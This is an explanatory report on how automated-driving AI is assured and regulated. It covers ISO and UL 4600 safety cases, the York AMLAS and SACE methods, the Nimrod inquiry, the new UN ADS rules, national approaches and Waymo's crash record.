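In September 2026 Chinese state media announced a new ISO project that is meant to supply some of the missing numbers. Experts from China and the United States jointly lead the project, with participants from Germany, France, Japan and elsewhere (王, 2026, *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*). The plan is to set quantitative indicators for AI safety and measures to control risk, from safety analysis to monitoring in service. It also includes requirements for model design and data sets, several levels of AI diagnostics, and redundancy.

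Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, cited a maximum failure rate for automated driving of one incident per 10,000 operating hours. Engineers would divide this allowance among the AI subsystems and the scenarios they face. In Wang's account, Li does not define an incident, and the rate means little without a definition.

The limit of one incident in 10,000 hours can hardly refer to deaths. Wäschle and colleagues put road deaths in the United States in 2020 at almost 40,000. Americans drove about 2.9 trillion miles that year, which at an average of 30 miles per hour means one death in roughly 2.4 million hours of driving. One death in 10,000 hours would be more than 200 times that rate. If an incident is any occasion on which the car stops and needs help, the limit is strict, because a taxi working 12 hours a day would have only one in more than two years.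 If an incident is a dangerous failure in the sense of IEC 61508, the limit is ten times looser than the weakest requirement for SIL 1 and a thousand times looser than the one for SIL 3. Until the project defines an incident, the limit cannot be ranked against a SIL.

A company can at least test the figure. About 30,000 hours without an incident would support it with 95 percent confidence, and a hundred cars running day and night could collect them in under two weeks. Dividing the figure among driving scenarios is harder. Suppose rain at night accounts for 1 percent of a car's operating hours, and the car has an incident every 1,000 hours in those conditions. That adds only 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 incidents per hour, a tenth of the allowance. The car could meet the overall limit even though its incident rate in rain at night is ten times that limit. Separate limits for each scenario would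 expose this, but each would need its own test hours.

The project's formal status is also unclear. DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) lists a technical report, TR 25026, that ISO's working group on automotive AI began on 2 June 2026. Its subject matches the project's, though neither DIN nor 王 connects the two. If they are the same project, its indicators will be informative rather than mandatory. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) lists a second report that the group began on the same day.

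ISO is turning PAS 8800 into a full standard. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026) records an earlier plan for another publicly available specification, but on 7 October 2026 ISO registered two parts as International Standards instead. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) is to contain definitions. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) is to set general requirements for any AI technology, and later parts are to add detail for particular methods such as machine learning.

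### Can anyone audit it?

The Chinese–American project responds to a complaint that current international standards on automotive AI contain only general principles, without detailed rules for automated driving. Regulators have a related problem. Britain and Germany proposed a United Nations working group on AI in vehicles in March 2025 because, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, approval authorities "lack a frame of reference for auditing such development processes". PAS 8800 had been out for three months by then and evidently had not solved the problem, though the comment was not about PAS 8800 in particular. Burton (2024), in *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Safety Standards*, had already called for an industry consensus on how to reach an acceptable level of safety.

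The UN group has since drafted a reference document. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the August 2026 version draws on ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and PAS 8800 and includes a table of "illustrative practices" for managing risks. An auditor could use the table to see what a careful manufacturer might do, but could not use it to fail a manufacturer for doing something else. The group now aims to submit a formal document in June 2027.

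ISO's reason for leaving out detailed requirements is also the reply to the critics. A fixed metric could be out of date before the committee approved it, and it could also mislead. If ISO had required 99 percent accuracy per image, the network that never detects people in dinosaur costumes would pass, because they appear in far fewer than 1 percent of images. Manufacturers would have a reason to improve accuracy on common images and neglect rare ones.

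This is a strong reason not to set numerical limits for the inside of a network, but a weaker reason not to set them for the vehicle. A limit on collisions per hour would apply whatever type of AI the car used, so a new type would not make it out of date. Researchers at Tsinghua University are working at the vehicle level. The university's *SOTIF Index-Based Driving Safety Evaluation Method for Automated Driving Systems* (2025) reports that they presented a UN working party with an index for evaluating driving safety. Li Jun, whose team developed the index, wants standards to set the indicators and the industry to develop the methods together, according to 四轮闲游日记's *中国工程院院士李骏:自动驾驶要保证全生命周期持续安全，而非一次性测试证明* (2026).

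Even without fixed numbers, an auditor can check whether a maker set its thresholds before testing, justified them and kept to them afterwards. This would catch a maker that lowered its limit after a bad result, but the auditor would need an outside figure for comparison to catch one that chose a lenient limit at the start and defended it well. Chinese carmakers may need such figures soonest, because the country's mandatory standard for automated driving takes effect on 1 July 2027 (Xiao and Ge, 2026, *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*).

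## The safety case: arguing for safety where no fixed test exists

The assurance argument in ISO/PAS 8800 is the car industry's version of an older tool, the safety case. In a safety case, a maker has to explain why its system is safe enough for a stated use and back each step with evidence. Engineers turned to safety cases when software first spread into safety-critical systems, because they had no settled practice to follow. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue that machine learning has put engineers in a similar position.

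### The parts of a safety case

Koopman (2021), a safety engineer, uses the example of a driverless car that has to avoid pedestrians. A safety case for it would contain:

- A **claim**, which is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. Here it is "System avoids pedestrians".
- An **argument**, which explains why the claim is true. The car detects pedestrians, steers around them, and stops if it can't. Each of these is a smaller claim that needs its own support.
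- **Evidence**, such as tests, analyses and simulations.
- The **context**, meaning the particular car, roads and speeds for which the maker makes the claim.
- **Assumptions**, which the maker relies on without proving them in this case. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects factory workers. It works only if the workers' body heat shows through their clothes, so the maker may have to restrict what they wear.

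Unlike a safety case, a checklist leaves out the argument for why a product is safe. Adler and Klaes point out that an auditor can check every document a standard demands, while the reason those documents are enough to show safety remains implicit. This causes trouble when the standards committee's assumptions, such as that safety functions are simple, no longer hold. A test report also lacks this argument. It may record that a car detected all 500 pedestrians on a test track, but the safety case has to explain why that result applies to a street where nobody has tested the car.

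### UL 4600

UL 4600 is the main standard for safety cases for autonomous vehicles. A trade article, Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, warned readers familiar with UL's product certificates that "UL 4600 is not a test". The standard lists the topics that a safety case must address, but prescribes no sensor, design or pass mark.

Chapters 5 to 17 cover these topics in numbered clauses. Each clause lists more detailed points, called "prompt elements", which UL grades as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, along with "pitfalls" to avoid. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third and current edition, describes its requirements as necessary but "possibly not sufficient", and UL expects design teams to add whatever else matters for their vehicle.

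The third edition of UL 4600 covers vehicles that can operate without human supervision, alone or in a group such as a platoon. UL's *Intent and key principles* mentions self-driving cars, mining and farm vehicles, and light drones. However, UL wrote the first edition's prompts around light road vehicles and made no special effort to cover other products. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) reports that the third edition added examples for trucks. A maker of mining vehicles therefore has to supply more of the topics itself. The standard leaves out the alertness of human drivers and covers information security mainly by requiring a security plan.

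Developers can use UL 4600 alongside the other road-vehicle standards. For instance, they can apply ISO 26262 to malfunctions and cite the results as evidence in the safety case. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) combines UL 4600 with ISO/TS 5083, the specification for complete driving systems.

### Indicators that a claim has failed

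A safety case that is sound at release can become wrong as the streets, the software or the traffic change. UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). Each SPI is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the maker has to respond.

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, distinguish lagging from leading safety performance indicators (SPIs). A lagging indicator counts harm or incidents that have already happened, such as collisions. A leading indicator gives an earlier warning, for example when a car's fail-safe functions activate unexpectedly often. UL does not accept lagging indicators alone. When an indicator shows a problem, the response may be to slow the vehicles down, keep them out of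 certain streets or, in an extreme case, ground the whole fleet. When the maker updates the software, it must consider whether the indicators need to change.

When an SPI crosses its threshold, the claim it monitors is false, but a claim can also be false while its SPI looks normal. A large safety case also has more claims than a maker can monitor. Ratiu and colleagues propose a second layer of indicators to catch such gaps. One would flag any accident that happened without warning from the lower-level SPIs. This improves the indicators, but only after an accident that may have hurt someone.

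### AMLAS: a safety case for the learned component

UL 4600 lists topics for a whole vehicle but gives no procedure for building the argument about a neural network. Researchers at the University of York wrote one, known as AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out in six stages. A pedestrian detector would go through them as follows:

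1. **Scoping.** Engineers take the safety requirements for the whole car and decide what the network must contribute. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the network must identify the people on or near it in their correct positions. If a conventional sensor does part of the job, the network's share is smaller.
2. **Requirements.** The team turns this into something it can measure. In one illustration, the network must place each person within five pixels of their true position and detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose and across a defined range of lighting. Experts or simulations then check that a network meeting these requirements would make the car safe.
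3. **Data.** The team specifies how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, and collects separate sets for development, internal testing and verification. Completeness is difficult even for a small task. With 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations. The team has to identify the missing ones and explain why the gaps are acceptable.
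4. **Learning.** Developers train several candidate networks, choose one and record the reasons for their decisions.
5. **Verification.** People sufficiently independent of the developers try to break the network with data the developers have never seen. They may also use mathematical proof, but its results can be hard to apply. A proof that the answer stays the same when pixel values change by less than 0.06 reveals little about how the network performs in rain.
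6. **Deployment.** The team installs the network in the car, tests it there and monitors the assumptions behind it. If the network is only for daylight, the car has to measure the light.

Each stage ends with a template for part of the argument, which the team fills in with its own evidence. The full process produces 34 documents and other items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), an AMLAS safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system. People who had no part in developing AMLAS wrote this safety case, so it is evidence that other engineers can follow the method.

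Paterson and colleagues expanded the last stage in 2025. A car's computer may need a lighter software library than the one used in training, and that library may store the network's weights less precisely. The team therefore repeats the verification on the car's own hardware. Monitoring must also check whether the original hazard analysis still holds. For example, deploying an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed a hazard its designers had missed. The tool could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue on its map.

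AMLAS mainly suits networks trained in advance on labelled data, and it has no pass mark either. The 0.93 is an example, and Paterson and colleagues list how to set precise figures among the open questions. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that their approach is "not precise about the level of evidence needed".

### SACE: from the component to the whole system

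Like ISO/PAS 8800, AMLAS takes the safety requirements for the whole vehicle as given. York's companion method, SACE, supplies them. Its latest version is *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, July 2026).

Engineers using SACE first define where the system will work and decide how detailed that description must be. For an office robot, it must distinguish glass doors from other doors, because some sensors cannot detect them. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, it must list children and adults separately. The engineers then identify hazardous scenarios and write a "safe operating concept", which specifies how the system must behave to control them. They break this down into requirements for each part of the design, using AMLAS for the learned parts, and look for new hazards that the design introduces.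 Finally, they verify the result.

SACE also requires an argument that the system stays safe outside its intended conditions. In AMLAS's daylight example, the car hands control to a human driver when it gets dark. A driverless taxi has no driver, so its maker needs to show that the car can recognise when it reaches the limit of those conditions and respond safely by itself.

SACE covers only work done before deployment, and only one autonomous system at a time. It also assumes that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe". York's researchers have since published a broader method, the BIG argument, which addresses technical and social questions in one safety case, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*.

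### A small case: pedestrians in daylight

Suppose a company claims that its driverless car "detects pedestrians well enough in daylight city traffic". It first has to define "well enough". At 50 kilometres per hour, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops in about 26 metres. The company therefore requires the car to detect any pedestrian in open view at least 30 metres away, and accepts a late detection in one encounter out of 10,000. The claim then depends on five smaller ones:

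| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The distance and error rate are safe enough | Hazard analysis, brake tests, reasons for accepting the rate | On a wet road the car brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared and needs 35 metres |
| The data represent daylight city traffic | Counts of images by street, weather, season and type of pedestrian | The company filmed only from April to September |
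| The network meets the requirement on new images | 30,000 encounters, chosen by a separate team, without a late detection | The test images have the same gaps as the training images |
| The network works as well in the car | Repeated tests on the car's computer and on a track | The car's computer processes fewer images per second |
| The car relies on the network only in daylight city traffic | Tests of the light sensor, the map limits and the car's response | The sensor detects darkness but not glare |

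The sub-claim about the data is the most likely to fail, because the company cannot inspect conditions that nobody thought to film, whereas it can test the brakes, the computer and the light sensor directly. Suppose low winter sun shines into the camera in a tenth of December encounters, and the network is late in one in 100 of these. The overall December rate is then one in 1,000, ten times the limit, even if the network never fails at any other time.

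The other evidence would not expose the problem. The separate team also used summer images, so its 30,000 successful encounters do not show how the system performs in low sun. The light sensor raises no alarm because low sun is bright. If a tenth of the test encounters had included low sun, the team would have expected about 30 late detections.

An SPI could reveal the failure after release. A hundred cars that each meet 200 pedestrians a day would record 20,000 encounters a day. At the accepted rate, two would involve a late detection, but on a December day about 20 would. The company could notice the increase within days and keep the cars off the road when the sun is low. But the count will be too low unless a second sensor detects the pedestrians the camera misses completely.

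### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case involved an aircraft with no learned software. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with another defence company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser.

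The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the government's inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that fuel had most likely reached a hot air duct, a danger present in the design for decades, and that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. Many of those involved had assumed that a plane with 30 years of service was "safe anyway" and treated the safety case as paperwork. When BAE handed over its work, it did not tell its customer that about 40 percent of the hazards were still open and 30 percent unclassified. QinetiQ supported the work without having read BAE's reports.

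The inquiry shows that an author, an adviser and a customer can all accept a bad safety case. It examined a single case that had failed, so it does not show how often safety cases fail. The hazard in that case was easier to find than a gap in training data would be, because an engineer could have looked at the fuel pipes and the duct.

### Who can refute the argument?

A company writing a safety case wants to conclude that its product is safe, so it tends to look for supporting evidence. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this confirmation bias among the main criticisms of safety cases, along with poor guidance on how to write them. One remedy is to write down the opposite of each claim and look for evidence that the opposite is true. Ratiu and colleagues do this for their own argument about SPIs and produce 11 challenges, including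 the possibility that no set of indicators is enough for a complex system on open roads. AMLAS has a similar safeguard, a separate verification team. Both approaches depend on people who are free to report bad news, and the example of the Nimrod's independent adviser shows that appointing someone to the role is not enough.

The reviewer also needs the skill to find the flaw. The practitioners interviewed for the 2018 study valued safety cases as a way to communicate across disciplines but reported a shortage of experienced people. For a learned component, a reviewer has to understand both machine learning and safety engineering. UL 4600 does little to solve this. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor to the text, the independent assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, while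 the development team's own experts assess the technical details. The assessor may also work for the same company as the developers. An assessor could confirm that the pedestrian case has evidence for all five sub-claims without noticing that every image was taken in summer.

Defenders can reply that a checklist needs skilled reviewers too, and that a written argument at least gives them specific claims to challenge. A reviewer who reads "the data represent daylight city traffic" can ask about driving in the dark. This is a good reply if outsiders can read the case, but UL 4600 doesn't require the maker to show it to anyone outside the company.

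Even a skilled reviewer may struggle to say how much confidence an argument deserves. Suppose a reviewer is 95 percent sure of each of the five sub-claims about pedestrians. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. If the doubts are related, for instance because two sub-claims rely on the same images, the chance could be anywhere from 75 to 95 percent. The 95 percent is also a personal judgement, so the calculation makes the result look more exact than it is. SACE marks the points in an argument where the maker must justify its confidence separately, such as the completeness of the list of hazards. This directs a reviewer to the weak points but does not give an overall level of confidence.

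The hardest objection to answer is that a company with poor safety work can hire good writers to produce a persuasive safety case. Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, have people who know the aircraft write them, and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. These changes make a bad argument easier to spot, but a reviewer who sees only the document still depends on the company's account of its own product. A regulator can reduce that dependence by receiving SPI data directly from the fleet and running some fixed tests of its own. For example, a fixed test on a bright December afternoon could expose a problem that a company missed because it had filmed only in summer, even if its written case was convincing.

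## Rules for driverless vehicles: the UN, China, the United States and Britain

New United Nations vehicle rules will require a manufacturer seeking approval for an automated driving system (ADS) to show its safety case to a government authority, whereas UL 4600 lets a company keep its safety case private. WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, adopted the new rules on 24 June 2026. It adopted two versions because its members work under two treaties with different legal effects.

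### One set of requirements, two treaties

The EU, Japan and other jurisdictions that use type approval apply UN Regulations under the 1958 Agreement and accept one another's approvals. The 1998 Agreement also includes countries that use self-certification, such as the United States. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Global Technical Regulation (GTR) under that treaty is a template, and each country decides whether and how to put it into national law.

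| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Legal effect | Binding in countries that apply it | None until a country adopts it into its own law |
| Who judges the evidence | A type-approval authority | Depends on the country |
| Status in December 2026 | Not yet in force | Established on 24 June 2026 |

Regulation No. 185 can enter into force on 30 January 2027 at the earliest. In a treaty notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object, and the Regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* wrongly put the wait at "roughly one month".

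The GTR has no such date because it binds nobody directly. Twelve parties voted for it, including China, the EU, Russia and the United States, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), says in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each party should next start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and that a party notifies WP.29 in writing if it finds it cannot do so.

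Both versions cover systems from Level 3 upwards. Regulation No. 185 applies to cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

Mutual recognition makes the judgement of the authority that grants an approval very important. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland asked in January 2026 whether the draft's competence requirements also applied to authorities that only receive an approval, and Britain replied that they applied only to the authority granting it. A country may therefore admit a driverless car based on a safety case that its own experts have never examined.

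### What the manufacturer has to produce

A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely more on management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026)). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the main requirements of the draft GTR.

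The manufacturer must run a safety management system that covers the vehicle from development to use on the road, with periodic internal and independent audits. It must also write a safety case arguing that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. The safety case describes in detail the operational design domain (ODD), which is where the car may drive, on what roads, at what speeds, in what weather and light, and among what traffic.

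The driving requirements are mostly qualitative. For example, the ADS "shall not cause a collision", must detect and respond to whatever is relevant to driving, and must try to reduce the severity of a crash it cannot avoid. Even the definition of a road user is still open. In May 2026, the advocacy group Sentient Futures proposed including animals in it. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the question was put off to a later meeting.

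Manufacturers have to combine simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. They also have to show that their simulations are credible, partly by documenting what each set of simulation tools covers and its limits. A simulator that leaves out glare, for instance, could run millions of kilometres in low winter sun without revealing that the sun blinds the camera. The authority can ask for demonstrations or more tests if it is not convinced.

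The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected that the simulation rules cover even the qualifications of individual staff but do not define how much validation is sufficient. The missing definition is the more serious problem, because two authorities could disagree about whether the same tests were enough without either misreading the rules.

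**The data recorder.** Each vehicle must store safety-related data, protect them from tampering, and let investigators retrieve them in a standard format. A May 2026 proposal, which the drafters later revised, called for images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it (GlobalAutoRegs). Such images would show an investigator whether a pedestrian was visible to the camera, but not why a neural network failed to respond to the pedestrian.

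**Monitoring and reporting.** After release, the manufacturer monitors its vehicles, investigates safety-relevant events, reports them to the authorities and uses what it learns to update its hazard analysis. The Alliance considers the draft's reporting thresholds too low. One covers injuries that need "medical attention", which the Alliance says could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. Another covers vehicles that have to be towed, although a light knock to a sensor can immobilise an automated car. These are fair objections to using the reports to count serious accidents, but minor events are much more common and so can reveal a problem sooner.

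The European Commission has tested whether events short of a crash can give warning. It applied two simple indicators to American driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports scores of 0.883 for distance to the vehicle ahead and 0.832 for time to collision. A score of 0.883 means that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 percent of the time.

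Such a score is of limited use for judging single events. Suppose a threshold catches 80 percent of crashes and wrongly flags 20 percent of normal stretches of driving, which is about what such a score allows. If one stretch in 100,000 ends in a crash, the threshold will produce about 25,000 false alarms for every crash it catches. A company could still learn something from a sudden rise in the total number of flags across its fleet.

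The UN rules require a way to update the software safely. A separate regulation, UN Regulation No. 156, requires manufacturers to have an audited process for software updates and to go back to the approval authority if an update affects an approved property of the vehicle.

Manufacturers do not yet have an agreed guide to the requirements. WP.29 has received a guidance and interpretation document, dated 13 November 2026, that is meant to explain them and suggest evidence without adding obligations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027, so Regulation No. 185 could be in force for weeks before its guidance is final. Britain has also found that the Regulation's requirements and assessment provisions do not fully match, with some of each lacking a counterpart (GlobalAutoRegs).

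### Almost nothing about learned software

CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, which helped write the rules, calls them "strictly technology-neutral" in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026). A car that drives with one large neural network has to meet the same requirements as a car that plans its route with hand-written code. The rules set no pass mark for a person detector or for the data used to develop it. The assessment covers the training data if the manufacturer uses them as evidence in its safety case or if the authority asks about them.

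The usual argument for applying the same rules to hand-written and machine-learned software is that rules specific to neural networks could soon be out of date, and that failing to detect a pedestrian is just as dangerous with either kind of software. However, an authority whose reviewers understand code but not data sets could easily accept a weak safety argument for a machine-learned component.

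Some governments already think the text needs additions. In October 2026 Japan raised three concerns about end-to-end systems, which drive with a single AI model: limited insight into how the model decides, behaviour that is hard to reproduce, and difficulty finding the root cause of an accident. Japan proposed that the drafting group identify the issues, discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules.

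Later that month, the Netherlands suggested a different remedy, in which manufacturers would run an audited "AI management system" covering data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. One stated advantage is that regulators would not need to re-approve updated models. That would be a considerable change. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records a discussion in which even OICA, the carmakers' association, supported the view that a new version of approved AI software is itself subject to approval.

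The Dutch proposal would suit a company that retrains its network every two weeks, since an authority could hardly review a new safety case that often. But the authority would have to trust the company to notice when retraining makes the car worse at something. An audit can show that the company repeats its tests after each update, but not that the tests cover the right conditions.

### Which driver is competent and careful?

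The UN texts require an ADS to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The Alliance objects that nobody can currently measure this. Draft guidance recorded by GlobalAutoRegs describes the phrase as a general concept and leaves each manufacturer to explain how it has applied it. The manufacturer can compare the ADS with a reference driver, work from the behaviour expected of a careful driver, or combine the two. The guidance does not presume that either approach is better.

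An earlier rule on automated lane keeping, UN Regulation No. 157 (2021), includes a reference driver, which is a model of how a driver responds when another car cuts in. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 7.6 metres per second squared (0.774 g). The system should avoid any crash that the model driver could have avoided.

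Suppose an authority used the same model for pedestrians. At 60 kilometres per hour, or 16.7 metres per second, and leaving out the moment the brakes take to build up, the model driver stops in

16.7 × 1.15 + 16.7² / (2 × 7.6) ≈ 37 metres

The car has to stop in time if someone steps out 45 metres ahead. If the person steps out 30 metres ahead, the model driver would hit them at about 38 kilometres per hour, so an automated car that did the same would meet the benchmark. But a computer that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes equally hard would stop in 23 metres, so the benchmark would allow an injury that the machine could easily have prevented.

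The model also covers only reaction and braking. A careful driver who sees a ball roll into the road slows down before any child appears. Behaviour-based approaches can include this kind of anticipation, for instance by requiring the car to slow down beside a playground. But someone has to write the list of behaviours, and it will have gaps for the same reason a specification of "pedestrian" does.

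A manufacturer can avoid both problems by comparing crash rates, but then it has to decide which drivers to count. Crash statistics include people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones. Suppose that such driving makes up 10 percent of all miles and accounts for 40 percent of injury crashes. The remaining drivers then have 60 percent of the crashes in 90 percent of the miles, so their crash rate is about a third below average. An automated car with a crash rate 20 percent below average would still crash more often than these careful drivers.

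The draft guidance asks manufacturers to account for national differences. If a manufacturer interprets this as using the local crash rate, the same benchmark will allow a more dangerous car in countries where human drivers crash more often.

Automated cars that are as safe as careful drivers can still increase the number of crashes if they lead to more driving. Suppose a town has 100 injury crashes a year, and would have 67 if everyone drove carefully. If automated cars matched careful drivers and took over half of the driving, the total would fall to about 83. But if cheap rides then doubled the distance the automated cars covered, the total would rise to 117.

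### Free from unreasonable risk

The other benchmark in the UN texts is that the ADS must be free from unreasonable risk. The term comes from ISO 26262, which defines it as risk judged unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts. Like the definition of "tolerable risk" in IEC 61508, this definition includes no numerical limit. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, stress that engineers, regulators, lawyers and the public need a common understanding of such terms to have the same expectations.

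The two benchmarks can give different answers. A car might crash far less often than any careful driver but sometimes drive into a clearly marked road closure, which almost no careful driver would do. It would pass a comparison based on total crashes, but an authority could still find the risk unreasonable, particularly if the manufacturer could remove it with a simple change. Conversely, a car might be slightly worse than a person at predicting what a cyclist will do next, and many people would accept that in return for a large reduction in other crashes.

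The Alliance would prefer future American rules to be based on unreasonable risk rather than on absolute demands, such as never causing a collision. It is right that no vehicle can be guaranteed to meet that demand. But the Alliance also wants objective, measurable requirements, and "unreasonable risk" is no easier to measure than "competent and careful". Either phrase must be defined by a figure or a test before a manufacturer can check its own compliance.

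As first published, the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), give one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion but let manufacturers justify a different measure. That rate is about four times stricter than the American average for 2020. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a vehicle meets it would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. At 30 miles per hour, that is 900 million miles, more than any manufacturer could drive before release.

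### How the national rules compare

| | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval route | Government approval before sale, with a compulsory national standard | Makers certify their own vehicles; states decide who may operate them | Type approval, then authorisation as self-driving |
| Benchmark | Built on the draft GTR | No federal benchmark for an ADS; recalls for unreasonable risk | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and safer roads overall |
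| Evidence | Built on the draft GTR, with more detailed provisions | No federal safety case; some states require permits | Evidence that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally |
| Reporting | Built on the draft GTR | Crash reports to NHTSA, plus state requirements | Duties on the authorised company; official investigations |

**China.** GB 44721-2026 covers Levels 3 and 4 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. At a meeting in January 2026, China's representative said the rule builds on the draft GTR but adds further and more detailed provisions to fit the country's regulatory system. This detail could help with the main weakness of the UN approach, because an inspector can fail a car for breaching a precise provision without having to show that its safety case is inadequate. The usual risk is that manufacturers will design for the provisions and neglect whatever they leave out.

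As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule for ADS. Federal vehicle standards must be objective, so that a manufacturer can test its own vehicle and know whether it complies. A safety case fits this system poorly because someone has to judge it. The Alliance supported adopting the GTR at the UN but warned that rules about a company's internal processes "exceed the traditional scope" of federal standards. Sidley expects that the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the UN text into its regulations.

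NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until 31 July 2027 on possible topics, including safety cases, safety management, work zones and remote assistance. It has also proposed a voluntary national programme with independent assessments of companies' safety processes, which the truck-equipment association NTEA describes in *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

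For now, US states differ widely in what they require. California requires permits from its motor vehicle department, and a further permit from its utilities commission to carry passengers. Texas for years required little more than insurance, registration, a data recorder and compliance with traffic law, and did not pass a law requiring state authorisation until 2025. A company can therefore lose permission to operate in one state while its vehicles keep running the same software in another.

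**Britain.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The second aim covers a town where cheap driverless rides increase the number of crashes, which the UN's comparison with a human driver does not. The government said in 2025 that it planned to fully implement the Act in the second half of 2027.

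Each authorised vehicle must have a company that is responsible for how it drives, and a person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while the system is in control. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information or give false information. This partly answers the objection that a company can hire good writers to cover up poor safety work, but it does not help when the company sincerely believes a bad argument.

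### Waymo's record

All of these systems rely on evidence from vehicles in use. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has more of this evidence than most companies. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

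This is strong evidence about the driving that makes up most of those miles. A stricter human benchmark shrinks Waymo's advantage but does not remove it. Waymo's rate of 18 would still be 73 percent lower than the rate of 67 for the careful drivers in the example above.

There is much less evidence on deaths. At the 2020 American average of about 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had three or four deaths in the same distance. By the usual calculation, driverless vehicles would need about 217 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they are no worse than that average, or some 340 million with one death. City streets are slower than the average American road, so the fair comparison is probably with a lower human rate, which would require still more miles.

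On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars still gave more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month, the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

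### What an average crash rate hides

The closure added no crashes to Waymo's record. A car that drives into a work zone when no workers are there counts as safe in crash statistics, although it would have made the same mistake with people in front of it. Regulators need reports of such events as well as crashes, and the UN rules provide for them in principle. The number of reports will depend on the reporting thresholds, which the Alliance wants to raise.

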